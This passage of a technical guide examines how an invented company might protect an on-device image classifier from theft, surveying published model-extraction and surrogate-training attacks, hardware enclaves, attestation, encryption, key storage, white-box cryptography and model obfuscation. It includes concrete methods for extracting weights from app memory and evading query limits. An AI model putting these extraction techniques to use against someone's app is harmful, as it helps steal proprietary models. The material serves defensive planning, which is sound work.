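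The calculation requires the attacker to know which base the developer used and how the app prepares its pictures. The developer must also have left the public base unchanged. The invented company trained its base further on scam images, which changes the features, so the same 1,281 queries would give the attacker only an approximate copy of the classifier. The pictures must differ enough for their features to give independent equations, and the scores must be exact or nearly exact. Networks that use 8-bit numbers often return a score with only 256 possible values, which adds a small error to every equation. An attacker can compensate by using more pictures than unknowns and finding the weights that fit best.

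### Copying deeper networks

Researchers have tried this method on commercial services. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied a linear classifier of handwritten digits from Amazon's machine-learning service with 650 queries in 70 seconds. They also copied a small neural network with 2,225 parameters (weights and biases). After about 11,000 queries, the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs.

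A ReLU network is linear only within separate regions of its input space, so it doesn't give one set of linear equations. Its slope changes abruptly wherever a hidden unit switches on or off, and the place and size of each change carry information about that unit's weights. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) used these changes to recover a network layer by layer. The attack extracted a digit classifier with about 100,000 parameters using roughly 3 million (2^21.5) queries, and the copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most 2⁻²⁵. At 10 milliseconds each, that many queries would take a little over eight hours.

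The recovery is exact, meaning that the copy has the original's weights, apart from the harmless swaps and rescalings described above and tiny numerical errors. Later work extended the attack to larger and deeper networks. One step of the 2020 attack, finding the sign of each unit's weights, could require searching every combination of signs in a layer. Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, replaced this search with a method that took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer for a network with about 1.2 million parameters in eight hidden layers. Other steps still limited the full attack to shallow networks. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) reported recovering most of the weights in every layer of eight-layer networks, where earlier methods had barely managed three.

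All of these attacks used numerical scores, often at very high precision. Recovering weights from labels alone, such as "scam" or "not scam", seemed far harder. In 2024 the best exact method worked only on networks with up to four hidden units. A year later, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2025) extracted nearly a million parameters from an image classifier with 832 units in four hidden layers. The attack uses the shape of the boundary where the label changes.

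The invented company's classifier is still a harder target than the ones in these experiments. It has 4 million weights and, if it takes pictures the same size as Google's sample, 150,528 inputs, while the image classifiers in the experiments took 3,072. The experiments also used plain layers, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, whereas phone classifiers reuse weights across the picture and round their arithmetic. These differences hinder the attack, but nobody has proved that they prevent it. The label-only attack went from four units to 832 in about a year, so a company that wants 12 months of secrecy shouldn't rely on the current limits.

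Most thieves don't need to recover the model exactly. They can train a surrogate on pictures labelled by the app's own answers. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) copied 34-layer image classifiers this way, typically with 60,000 queries, and made a usable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for as little as $30. At 10 milliseconds per query, 60,000 queries take ten minutes. The surrogate has different weights and makes some different mistakes, but it may still be good enough to sell. However, results on a laboratory model can overstate the danger to a particular app. In *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) re-ran published attacks and defences on real-world models and found that they may perform worse than their papers report.

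### Returning less

The obvious way to keep answers from leaking the model is to make them less informative. The scam app only needs to show or withhold a warning, so it could return a label without a score, and customers would lose nothing.

For a linear classifier, though, returning only the label delays the attacker very little. Suppose the two-input classifier returns only whether f(x) is at least zero. The device holder finds that the label changes at x₁ = 0.5 along the first axis and at x₂ = 1/3 along the second. The weights are therefore in the ratio 2 to 3. Their overall size stays unknown but doesn't affect any label. Finding each crossing point to within a millionth takes about 20 queries, since each query halves the remaining interval. For the last layer with 1,280 features, the attacker needs 1,280 crossing points, which they can find by blending pairs of pictures. This takes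 about 25,600 queries, or just over four minutes instead of 13 seconds. The limited precision of picture files would increase this somewhat.

Rounding the score helps even less. On the 0-to-1 scale, the three scores in the worked example are 0.269, 0.731 and 0.881. Rounding them to two decimal places still gives w = (1.99, 2.99) and b = −0.99. Rounding to one decimal place gives w = (1.69, 3.04) and b = −0.85. This copy is noticeably worse, but extra queries would improve it. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five places made no difference to their attacks, and that scores with two or three places were still much more useful than labels alone.

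Suppose a large network has four million 8-bit weights, or 32 million bits in total. In the best case for the owner, every weight is an independent secret. Each label reveals at most one bit, so exact recovery would then take at least 32 million queries, or 3.7 days at 10 milliseconds each. With 8-bit scores, the minimum falls to 4 million queries, or about 11 hours. A real attack on such a network might take far longer. But the weights of an adapted public model are far from independent secrets, and an attacker can build a surrogate without recovering them all.

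Returning only labels is still worthwhile because it adds almost no overhead, as long as the comparison with the threshold happens inside the obfuscated part. If the app's own code does the comparison instead, the exact score passes from the model to the app, and a device holder can read it at that point even if the screen shows only a label.

Some defences go further and return deliberately misleading answers. Nayan and colleagues list several, including adaptive misinformation, which gives wrong answers to inputs that look unlike the classifier's normal ones. An attacker with realistic pictures is less likely to trigger it, and a customer with an unusual but genuine picture may get a false warning. If the added errors are random, an attacker can run the same picture many times and average out the errors.

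Limiting the number of queries would hinder every attack described here, but the device holder can get around the limit. At 200 pictures a day, 1,281 queries would take nearly a week and 60,000 would take 300 days. The app would have to keep its count on the device, where the holder can reset it by reinstalling the app or restoring a saved copy of its data. They can also run 100 copies in emulators, which cuts the 300 days to three.

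Even ideal obfuscation doesn't guarantee a limit on how often someone can query the classifier, because the virtual black box definition sets no fixed limit on queries. Obfuscation could hide the code that counts them, but the program can't detect that the device holder has restored an earlier count. A limit holds only if the count is kept somewhere the device holder can't reset it, such as the company's server.

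## Checking what hardware protection a device gives an app

Nobody has shown that software obfuscation can hide the weights of a typical classifier, so a company may hope its customers' hardware can protect them. Most phones and many PCs have some kind of isolated area, but it helps only if the manufacturer lets ordinary apps run their own code there. The area also needs enough memory for the model and, for larger models, access to the graphics processor or NPU.

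The company would also need attestation. Customers can read anything in the installation package, so the company would have to send the weights separately, and only to code that has proved to the company's server that it is running in isolation.

### Desktop computers

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) came closest to what a model owner wants. From 2015, an app on an Intel Core processor could create an enclave that the operating system couldn't read. Intel later dropped SGX from its desktop and laptop chips. Hackaday's *SGX Deprecation Prevents PC Playback Of 4K Blu-ray Discs* reported that the data sheet for the 12th-generation Core processors listed SGX as deprecated. 4K Blu-ray copy protection depended on SGX, so the discs would no longer play on PCs with those chips.

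Older PCs still have SGX, but they have lost the usual way of proving it to a server. Intel says all consumer processors with SGX support an attestation scheme called EPID, but it shut down its EPID attestation service on 2 April 2025. Intel's list of chips with SGX contains only Xeons, which mostly go into servers and workstations, though Intel warns that the list may omit older chips. Intel has no plans to drop SGX from its Xeon Scalable server processors.

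Windows has its own enclave, built on virtualization-based security (VBS). A hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating system, sets aside memory that neither the app nor the rest of Windows can read. Microsoft calls this a software-based trusted execution environment. It requires Windows 11 build 26100.2314 or later with VBS switched on, which should be the default. Outside developers need an account with Microsoft's Trusted Signing service to use it. Code inside the enclave can call only a limited set of Windows functions and cannot use the graphics processor or NPU, so the developer would have to build a CPU-only inference library.

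Microsoft introduced VBS enclaves in July 2024 and began phasing them out on Windows 11 23H2 and earlier less than a year later, TechSpot reported. According to a copy of Microsoft's notice in the forum thread *VBS enclaves deprecated on Windows 11 23H2 and earlier*, existing enclaves keep working on those versions until their developer has to sign them again, and the new signature works only on version 24H2 and later. A company that fixed a bug in its enclave would have to sign it again, so the fixed enclave would not run for customers on older versions.

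### Phones

Most Android phones have Arm TrustZone, which divides the processor into a normal world for Android and its apps and a secure world for sensitive tasks such as key management. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the secure world typically has 10 to 32 MB of memory and no access to accelerators. The invented company's 4 MB of weights would fit. But the secure world runs a specialised operating system, and the device maker decides which programs may run on it, so an app from a store can't install anything there.

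Android also has a virtualization framework, which runs code in a virtual machine separate from the rest of the system. Google's hypervisor for it, pKVM, has about one-fiftieth as much code as the Linux kernel, according to the Android Developers Blog (2023). A phone may support protected virtual machines, whose memory Android can't read, or only unprotected ones, which don't help a model owner, so the developer has to check for each kind separately. The framework also has uses other than hiding things from the device holder. For example, Android's Terminal app runs Debian Linux in a virtual machine, according to Android Authority.

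In principle, a protected virtual machine is well suited to keeping a model secret. Each one has a 32-byte secret that Android can't read. In Android 14, the phone derives this secret from several inputs, including the system software, the code inside the virtual machine and a random value specific to the device. If an attacker changes the code, the altered machine gets a different secret and can't decrypt what the original stored. An app update also changes the secret, so the company might have to send its model again after every update.

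Android's virtualization interfaces are "not available to third party apps", according to Google's *Android Virtualization Framework API*. Android 14 restricted them to privileged apps, and Android 15 opened them to all preinstalled apps. A developer can grant the permission by hand for testing, but can't reasonably expect customers to do the same. The document doesn't cover access in later versions, so a company would need to check each new Android release. A phone maker could agree to preinstall the company's app, but that would cover only that maker's phones. The hypervisor also varies between phones, since Qualcomm has replaced pKVM with its own hypervisor, Gunyah, on its chipsets.

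Apple's Secure Enclave, a separate processor inside iPhones and recent Macs, runs only Apple's software. Apps can create and use keys through it, but they can't load a classifier into it. Newer Apple systems also have isolated compartments called exclaves, which Apple uses for its own services. Memory Integrity Enforcement, which arrived with the iPhone 17, is open to other developers. It blocks many attacks that exploit memory errors in an app, but it doesn't give the app a place to hide data from the operating system.

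The table shows what an ordinary developer can use. The share of PCs that are eligible depends on how long a company's customers keep their computers, so for PCs the last column gives the eligibility conditions instead of a percentage.

| Protection | Who may load code | Memory for the app's code and model | Graphics processor or NPU | Devices open to an ordinary app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX on PCs | Developers approved by Intel | 128 MB on 10th-generation chips | No | Older PCs only, without Intel's EPID service |
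| Windows VBS enclaves | Developers with a Trusted Signing account | Developer sets the size | No | PCs with Windows 11 24H2 or later and VBS on |
| Arm TrustZone | Device makers | Typically 10–32 MB | Normally no | None |
| Android protected virtual machines | Makers of preinstalled apps | Developer sets a maximum | No | None |
| Apple Secure Enclave | Apple | None | No | None |

### Why a key store can't protect a running model

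Phones let ordinary apps use one piece of isolated hardware, the key store, which creates a secret key, never releases it, and uses it at the app's request. The Secure Enclave provides the key store on iPhones, and Android's Keystore usually relies on TrustZone or a separate security chip.

Suppose the company encrypts its model with a file key, and then encrypts the file key so that only one phone's key store can recover it. When the customer opens the app:

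1. The app sends the encrypted file key to the key store.
2. The key store decrypts it and returns the file key to the app.
3. The app uses the file key to decrypt the 4 MB of weights.
4. The runtime reads the weights from ordinary memory and calculates the score.

The phone's own key never leaves the hardware, but the file key leaves it in step 2, and the weights are in ordinary memory from step 3 onward. Having the key store decrypt the whole file wouldn't help, because it can't run a neural network and would have to return the decrypted weights to the app.

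A key store can still tie an encrypted file to one phone, so a copy can't be decrypted on another. This protects the file from someone who obtains only a copy, but not from someone who has the phone and can read the app's memory.

### What app attestation proves

Apple and Google both offer services that help a company's server decide whether to trust a request from its app. With Apple's App Attest, the Secure Enclave creates a key for one installation of the app. Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine Apple device and to an app with the company's identifier. The app signs later requests with that key. Apple designed App Attest for iPhones and iPads, so a company with a Mac app should check whether it works on Macs.

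Google's Play Integrity gives the company's server a signed verdict on whether the app is the version Google Play distributed, whether the user's account obtained it there, and whether the phone passes Google's checks. The strongest device verdict requires evidence from the phone's hardware and, on Android 13 or later, a security update from the past year.

These services help a company reject repackaged apps, emulators and scripts that imitate the app. The company's server can refuse to send the weights to any device that fails the check. The server has to make that decision because an attacker can remove a check from the app itself. If the company includes the weights in the installation package, however, the attacker has them before any check takes place.

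A device can pass the check and still expose the weights, because the verdict covers the app and device only at the time of the check, and the weights are loaded into ordinary memory afterwards. An attacker could pass the check on an untouched phone and then use a flaw in its operating system to read the app's memory. Some compromised phones may also pass.

### How ASGARD and TZ-LLM protect a running model

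Two research prototypes show what full protection would require. ASGARD, which Moon and colleagues built on an Android 13 board with a Rockchip processor, runs an entire neural network inside a protected virtual machine, including the work done by the NPU. The virtual machine starts only if the platform is genuine, the manufacturer's lock on the system software is intact, and the model owner has signed the virtual machine's software. The platform gives the virtual machine one key to prove its identity to the owner's server, which then sends the model over an encrypted connection. A second key encrypts the model for storage, so later starts don't need another download.

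An NPU can read memory without going through the CPU. Malicious software that controlled the NPU, or another component with the same ability, could copy the weights even though the operating system couldn't read them. A hardware unit called an IOMMU controls which memory each of these components can reach. ASGARD's hypervisor takes control of all the IOMMUs during startup. When the enclave needs the NPU, the hypervisor lets the NPU, but no other such component, access the enclave's memory and blocks the operating system from the NPU's controls. The hypervisor resets the NPU whenever control of it passes between the operating system and the enclave, which clears leftover data.

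This protection slowed the networks very little. MobileNetV1, a small image classifier, took 2.01% longer than it did without protection. Most of the overhead comes from switching the processor between the enclave and Android, for example when the NPU can't perform an operation. The team grouped these operations to reduce switching, which cut the overhead for one text network from 33.88% to 3.26%. After grouping, the overhead across six networks ranged from −1.36% to 6.07%. The negative figure means that one protected network ran slightly faster than its unprotected version, whose operations hadn't been grouped.

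*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used TrustZone to protect language models, which are far larger. One of the models had about 8 GB of weights, too much to keep permanently in secure memory on a phone. TZ-LLM therefore enlarges the secure area for each request. It reserves a block of memory, loads encrypted weights into it, closes the block to the ordinary operating system and decrypts the weights. A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the system can run the first layers while it loads the next.

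TZ-LLM splits the NPU's driver, the software that controls the chip. About 1,000 lines run in the secure world and start the protected jobs. The ordinary driver, an estimated 60,000 lines including the system code it depends on, still handles scheduling and power. Before a protected job, the secure part blocks the operating system from the NPU's controls, waits for any ordinary job to finish, and only then gives the NPU access to secure memory. If it gave access earlier, an ordinary job still running could read the weights.

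Huang and colleagues report that TZ-LLM adds 5.2–28.3% to the time before a model produces its first token (a word or part of a word) and slows the rest of the answer by 1.3–4.9%. Wang and colleagues' own results confirm these figures, but the figures are averages and compare TZ-LLM with an unprotected model that also loads from storage for every request. In a separate test with 128-token prompts, the extra delay before the first token reached 55.3%. On a set of short chats, TZ-LLM had an overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times compared with an unprotected model already in memory. A 4 MB classifier could avoid most of this overhead by staying in secure memory.

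The larger obstacle is that an app developer can't install either system. ASGARD adds about 2,200 lines to the phone's hypervisor, and TZ-LLM changes the secure world's operating system and the Linux kernel. Moving ASGARD to another chip takes further work. On Google's Pixel 6, for example, the hypervisor would have to reset the accelerator through the secure world. Huang and colleagues write that mobile developers lack a widely adopted way to run models in a TEE, which they describe as an open problem.

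### What an owner of the machine can still do

ASGARD and TZ-LLM are designed to resist an attacker who controls the operating system but doesn't tamper with the hardware. Someone who has the device can control the operating system and tamper with the hardware. TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so an attacker with the right equipment might read the weights from the memory chips, and neither prototype tries to prevent this. Arm's planned Confidential Compute Architecture would encrypt an enclave's memory, but Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no mobile device had such hardware.

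The two teams also leave out side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing. TZ-LLM exposes the size of each block of weights and the length of each NPU job to the ordinary operating system. Wang and colleagues think this could reveal a model's structure but not its weights.

Commercial enclaves have had similar weaknesses. Intel's *2022.1 IPU* (2022) warned that someone with physical access to a debugging interface might obtain protected information from some processors with SGX, including 6th-generation Core chips. Intel rated the flaw medium severity, but the scoring system gives lower scores to flaws that require physical access, which a device holder always has.

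A Windows user can also exploit their control of the software. Microsoft's *Guidance for blocking rollback of Virtualization-based Security (VBS) related security updates* (2024) describes a flaw that let an administrator replace updated system files with older versions. The holder of a home PC is its administrator, and could use such a flaw to restore a weakness that Microsoft had already fixed. They could also run Windows on their own hypervisor and read the memory that Windows has isolated. The company's server can detect this only through attestation rooted in the hardware.

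The copying attacks described earlier would work even against a perfect enclave, because it still answers queries. ASGARD, however, returns only the label and keeps the score inside the enclave.

### Why the weakest device sets the level of protection

Suppose enclaves protected the invented company's classifier perfectly on 60% of its customers' devices, and the other 40% ran the same classifier in ordinary memory. The company earlier estimated its expected yearly loss from stolen weights at $20,000. The enclaves would save close to none of that, rather than the 60%, or $12,000 a year, that the company might expect.

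A thief needs only one copy of the weights and can take it from whichever device is cheapest to buy and attack. For example, if extraction costs $50,000 on a device with an enclave and $2,000 on one without, and a used phone costs $100, the thief pays $2,100. That total is the same even if only 1% of customers have unprotected devices. Protecting more devices therefore doesn't make the weights harder to steal until the company stops sending the same weights to unprotected ones.

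On a PC, the thief can switch off VBS so that the enclave fails to start. If the app then loads the same model into ordinary memory, the thief has bypassed the enclave without having to buy a weaker device.

A company with some protected devices can choose a fallback for the others as follows:

1. Decide what counts as protected. At a minimum, the company's own code must run in isolation, the model must fit and run fast enough, and the server must be able to verify all this through attestation.
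2. Count the customers who qualify. The company can add a compatibility check to an ordinary release and collect the results for a month before building anything else.
3. Choose what everyone else gets. The options are a weaker classifier that the company can afford to lose, classification on a server, or no classification at all. If none is acceptable and everyone must have the full model locally, the company shouldn't pay for enclaves to keep the weights secret.
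4. Keep the full model out of the installation package, and have the server send it only to an enclave that passes attestation.
5. Give the fallback to any device that fails the check, whatever the reason. An error must never lead the app to load the full model into ordinary memory.
6. Repeat the check at every release, and stop sending new models to system versions with known flaws. This can't recover models that those devices already hold, so the company still needs a plan for a leak.

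The invented company has 100,000 customers, of whom 70,000 use the phone app and 30,000 the desktop app. None of the phones qualifies, and only 18,000 of the desktops pass the compatibility check, so the other 82% of customers would need a fallback. The company estimates that a Windows enclave would cost $40,000 a year to build and maintain, not counting the fallback. That is twice its expected loss from stolen weights, so it decides not to build the enclave and to treat every customer's device as exposed.

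## Encrypting the model file and storing the key

The invented company has decided to treat every customer's device as exposed, so it can protect its model only in software. Encryption is the most familiar way to do this. Because the app has to decrypt the model before using it, the company must also decide how the app gets the key.

### From the build server to working memory

An encrypted model goes through six steps:

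1. The company's build server generates a random file key and encrypts the finished model with it. AES, the standard cipher for this job, has a mode called GCM that also produces a tag, a short value that exposes any later change to the file.
2. Customers receive the encrypted model inside the installation package or as a separate download.
3. The app obtains the file key.
4. The app checks the tag and decrypts the model into working memory.
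5. The runtime loads the model from that memory and classifies images.
6. When the customer closes the scanner, the app overwrites the key and the decrypted model before it returns the memory to the operating system.

Decrypting the model adds little delay. Nayan and colleagues decrypted a 1 MB model with AES on a Pixel 6 phone in 0.02 seconds, so the company's 4 MB model would take about 0.08 seconds. Encrypted data doesn't compress, so the company should compress the model before encrypting it if it wants a smaller download.

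Careless developers can undo this protection in several ways. Some still use obsolete algorithms such as DES, a cipher whose 56-bit keys an attacker can try one by one. *A Measurement Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Embodied AI Mobile Applications* (2026) counted 12,975 cryptographic mistakes, including the use of DES, in 507 apps for robots and similar machines, though the count covers all the cryptography in those apps, not just model files. An app that writes the decrypted model to a temporary file leaves a readable copy in storage. LiteRT's GPU support can also leave one, because it has an option to save compiled code and model data to disk so that it starts up faster next time.

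Developers also neglect to overwrite the model before freeing its memory. Sun and colleagues describe 15 models that they recovered from running apps, and 12 of them were still intact when the app freed the memory. Overwriting them would at least have shortened the time they were exposed.

### Where the app gets the key

| Source of the file key | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
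| The app's own code | Scanning packages for readable models | Finding the key in the same package |
| The app's signature | Moving the encrypted model and its decryption code into another app | Calculating the key from a public certificate |
| A hardware key store | Copying the app's files to another device | Reading the app's memory on the same device |
| The company's server | Decrypting the package without contacting the company | Passing the server's check, then reading the app's memory |

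Storing the key in the app's code is the easiest option to set up and the weakest. A developer can split the key into pieces and scatter them through the code, but the app has to reassemble them before it can decrypt the model. Every customer's copy contains the same key, so a thief who finds it can publish it for everyone to use.

Every Android app carries a signing certificate that identifies its developer, and the app can calculate the file key from this certificate each time it starts. If a thief copies the model and the decryption code into a different app, that app has a different certificate and calculates the wrong key. But the original certificate comes with every copy of the original app, so a thief who works out the formula can calculate the key on any computer.

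Each phone's key store holds a key that belongs to that phone, but the installation package is the same for everyone, so the file key has to be encrypted separately for each phone. The app can generate a key pair in its key store and send the public key to the company's server. The server uses it to encrypt the file key so that only that phone can recover it. If developers avoid running a server by shipping the file key in the package and moving it into the key store on first launch, a thief can take it from the package without breaking into the key store.

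With a server, the company can count devices, refuse versions it has withdrawn and demand app attestation before it releases a key. It can't take back a key that a device has already received. The check also depends on the proof the app presents. Sun and colleagues found face-recognition toolkits that checked the developer's licence before decrypting the model, but developers had shipped the licence file unprotected in hundreds of apps, so anyone could copy it.

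### What Apple and the Android runtimes offer

Core ML, Apple's software for running models, has combined server and local key storage since 2020. The developer creates a key in Xcode, Apple's development tool, and Apple keeps a copy on its servers. Xcode encrypts the model when it builds the app. Core ML fetches the key the first time the app loads the model, so the device must be online for that first load. The operating system then stores the key so the app can work offline. Core ML decrypts the model in memory and never writes the decrypted version to storage.

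With Core ML's encryption, the developer needs no key server and very little extra code. But it protects only the copies on Apple devices, so a thief could still take the example company's weights from an unencrypted Android or Windows version.

LiteRT has no built-in equivalent, but both it and ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's software for running models, can load a model from memory instead of a file. An Android developer therefore decrypts the model in the app's own code, passes the result to the runtime and arranges key delivery separately. Nayan and colleagues report that MindSpore, Huawei's machine-learning framework, does include encryption, and that Samsung's Knox security software encrypts models in various formats. They add that such tools usually tie a developer to one framework or one vendor's products.

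### How many apps encrypt their models

The usual baseline is a survey by Sun and colleagues, who collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores. They found 1,468 apps that used local machine learning, of which 602 (41%) left their models unprotected. The share of machine-learning apps with protected models was 26% on Google Play and 66% on 360 Mobile Assistant.

To recognise encrypted files, the team measured how random their bytes looked. A byte can take 256 values. If value i makes up a share pᵢ of a file, the file's entropy in bits per byte is

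H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p₂₅₆ log₂ p₂₅₆),

where values that never occur add nothing. A file that repeats one value has an entropy of 0, and a file with four equally common values has an entropy of 2. The maximum is 8, when all 256 values are equally common. Good encryption comes very close to the maximum, while the unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. The team set its threshold for encryption at 7.99 and ruled out compressed files, which also score high, by checking their type.

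The test can't show how well the encryption protects the model, so an app that stores the key beside the file still passes. The test also misses simple obfuscation, such as replacing each byte value with a different one, because this leaves the entropy unchanged.

Later counts used different samples and definitions, so they don't form a trend. Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *DeMistify*, examined 15,435 models in 1,511 popular Google Play apps from September 2021. They found 61% in a readable standard format, 37% in custom formats that common tools couldn't parse, and only 2% encrypted. Nayan and colleagues searched about 210,000 Android packages dating from 2020 onwards and could extract 49% of the models in readable form, or 34% when they counted identical models only once.

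*Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), the newest count, analysed 1,137 Core ML files from Apple's platforms, many of which carried Apple's internal build codes. The researchers could read the weights in 368 of them and found no encryption that their scanner recognised. Apple offers model encryption to developers but evidently doesn't apply it to all of its own models.

### Recovering encrypted models from running apps

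Sun and colleagues also tested whether encryption kept a model secret once the app was running. They ran apps with encrypted models on their own phones and searched the memory for decrypted copies, allowing about two hours per app. They tried 82 apps but could start the machine-learning feature in only 29, partly because some apps required a local phone number or bank account. They recovered models from 18 of the 29 (62%), or 22% of all 82, although they report in their abstract that they succeeded with 66% of protected apps.

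The 62% figure is the better guide to how well encryption protects a running model, because an app that never starts its classifier never decrypts it. The tools were deliberately simple, so a skilled attacker would probably have done better. Many developers buy their models from the same suppliers, and the team counted 347 apps that used the 18 recovered models with the same protection.

Adding layers of encryption didn't stop the team from extracting models. One loan app encrypted each model, packed the encrypted models together and encrypted the package again, but the team still found decrypted models in memory. Another app encrypted both its model and the code that ran it. The team's standard method failed, but they recovered the model by searching a larger area of memory.

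Nayan and colleagues tried the same tool on ten encrypted models but couldn't extract a complete, usable copy of any. They conclude that even traditional encryption is highly effective against large-scale extraction. *THEMIS* (2025) also reports failures with apps whose developers had written their own decryption functions, which the extraction tool didn't recognise.

Their conclusion is right for someone who wants models from thousands of apps, but many of the obstacles they met wouldn't stop a competitor who wants one particular model. The competitor can open a local bank account, or spend a week working out an unfamiliar decryption function. An app can add to that work by refusing to run when it detects a debugger.

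### Using a model without decrypting it

A thief may be able to use the model without finding the decrypted copy, because the app already contains code that obtains the key, decrypts the model, prepares the picture and returns a score. The thief can call that code with their own pictures.

Ren and colleagues built a tool that does this automatically. It identifies the functions an app calls to use its model, works out their order and inputs, and calls them inside the app. Any licence check among those functions still passes, because the thief is using the licensed app. The tool worked on 1,250 of the 1,511 apps, or 83%.

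Custom file formats gave no protection against this. The tool succeeded with 940 of 1,025 apps that used them, compared with 274 of 401 apps whose models were in readable formats. It succeeded with only 38 of 85 apps with encrypted models. Encryption may have made some of these models harder to use, but the team examined 50 failures across all the apps and attributed most to limitations of its software. The lower success rate with encrypted models is therefore weak evidence that encryption stops reuse.

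The thief ends up with a working classifier but not its weights. A competitor could run the component on a server and sell its outputs, but would have to keep using the original app's code and couldn't retrain the model. The outputs are enough to train a surrogate model, however. Ren and colleagues trained a surrogate on a face-analysis app's outputs, altered images to fool the surrogate, and then tried those images on the original. The success rate against the original was 11% with a surrogate trained on 3,000 images and 42% with one trained on 24,000.

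### Binding the model to the app

Hua, Li and Wang, in *MMGuard*, tried to make a stolen model file useless outside its own app. Their tool works on finished Android apps and doesn't retrain the model:

1. The developer supplies a secret message, and the tool hashes it to produce a signature.
2. A random-number generator turns the signature into a key as long as the list of weights in one of the model's layers.
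3. The tool subtracts the key from those weights, number by number, and saves the results in the model file.
4. When the app classifies an image, it generates the same key and adds it back.

The linear classifier from the earlier example has w = (2, 3) and b = −1. If the key is (5, −1), the file contains the weights (−3, 4). For the input (1, 1), the app restores the original weights and gets 2 + 3 − 1 = 4, while a thief who runs the file without the key gets −3 + 4 − 1 = 0. The app also hashes the model file when it starts and stops if the file has changed.

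On five common image networks, MMGuard added an average of 449 milliseconds to start-up time and at most 16 milliseconds to each classification. For MobileNet, the network most like the invented company's, start-up took 112 milliseconds longer. Hua and colleagues report that MMGuard protected 37 of 58 apps automatically, but Huang and colleagues give 37 of 43. Most failures involved unusual file formats or operations that the tool didn't support.

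MMGuard replaces a large secret, the weights, with a small one, the signature. Hua and colleagues suggest keeping the signature in secure memory or on a server. But the app still has to generate the key and restore the weights in ordinary memory. Huang and colleagues note that an attacker can study or alter the code that does this. MMGuard also wouldn't stop a thief who calls the app's functions, because the app would supply the correct key.

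### Hiding the key in lookup tables

White-box cryptography is an attempt to hide a key from someone who can watch the decryption code run. Chow, Eisen, Johnson and van Oorschot proposed a version for AES in *White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation* (2002). AES repeatedly combines a byte of data, x, with a byte of the key, k, and looks up the result in a public table S. Chow and colleagues merged the two operations into a new table,

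T(x) = S(x ⊕ k),

where ⊕ flips each bit of x for which the matching bit of k is 1. The program then needs only T and never handles k on its own.

A toy cipher with two-bit numbers shows why this isn't enough. Suppose S turns 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 2, 0, 3 and 1, and the key is 3. The merged table T then turns 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 1, 3, 0 and 2. The key doesn't appear in T, but an attacker who knows S can still find it. T turns 0 into 1, and S turns only 3 into 1, so the key must be 3.

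Chow and colleagues therefore scrambled the output of each table with a secret random rearrangement and built the reverse rearrangement into the next table. The two cancel out, so the cipher still gives the right result, but an attacker can no longer compare a single table with S. The tables take up about 770 KB to hide a 16-byte key.

Attackers have broken most published designs. Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi showed in 2004 how to recover the key from Chow and colleagues' tables in about 2³⁰ steps, which is little work for an ordinary computer. In 2016, Bos, Hubain and colleagues extracted keys from several implementations by recording their memory accesses and analysing them statistically, without first learning how each design worked.

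Public contests have produced similar results. Designers submitted 94 AES programs to the WhibOx contest in 2017, and competitors extracted the key from every one. Only 13 programs lasted more than a day, and the strongest lasted 28 days. The three winning designs of the 2019 contest survived until it closed, but Goubin, Rivain and Wang broke them in work published in 2020. A commercial product might last longer, because contest entrants had to submit source code, whereas vendors can hide their designs and add other protections. But a company that wants 12 months of secrecy can't count on getting it.

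A more basic problem with white-box cryptography is that a thief could get the model without extracting the key. They could use the tables to decrypt the model, or wait until the app decrypts it and copy the result from memory. White-box cryptography suits an app that needs to protect a key it uses repeatedly, such as one for authorising payments. The scam classifier's key is worth stealing only because it decrypts the model, and the app already does that on every customer's device.

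### What the invented company gains from encryption

Encryption would stop anyone who only unpacks the app from reading the company's model. Someone who scans thousands of packages for readable models would move on to the next app, and so would many hobbyists. Encryption also protects the file on download servers and in backups. If the company delivers a new model a week before launch and releases the key on launch day, nobody can study the model in advance. If each release has its own key, a leaked key doesn't decrypt later versions.

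The company had estimated a 10% chance each year that a competitor would steal its weights, for an expected annual loss of $20,000. It guesses that encryption would lower the chance to 7% and save $6,000 a year. Running a small key server would cost $3,000 a year, so the company encrypts the model on every platform and has the server release the key to each installation after app attestation. The company turns down a white-box product because it would cost another $15,000 a year, more than encryption would save.

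## Disguising the model's structure and weights

A thief who copies the decrypted model from the app's memory usually gets a standard file, which free tools can open, convert and retrain. Obfuscating the model makes that copy harder to use.

### Five changes to a small network

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ + 3)

z = 2h₁ − h₂ − 1

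For the input (1, 2), h₁ is 3 and h₂ is 2, so z = 6 − 2 − 1 = 3. A LiteRT file for this network lists two operators of the type "fully connected", one per layer. It also contains their weights, the length of each layer's output and the connections between the layers.

Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, describe a tool that makes five changes to such a file and builds a matching version of the runtime:

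1. The tool gives each operator its own random name, such as "qvxlem" and "rodpaz", so a reader can't see that both are fully connected. It adds a copy of the fully connected code to the runtime under each name.
2. It moves the weights and biases out of the file and into that compiled code. All the file now reveals about qvxlem is where its input comes from and where its output goes.
3. It falsifies the output lengths. The true lengths are 2 and 1, but the file might give 2 for both. The runtime ignores these figures because the compiled code has the right ones.
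4. It adds shortcuts. The file might list x₁ and x₂ as extra inputs to rodpaz, whose code ignores them.
5. It adds inert layers. A third operator, "ulbwit", takes h₁ and h₂ and passes a result to rodpaz, whose code ignores that too.

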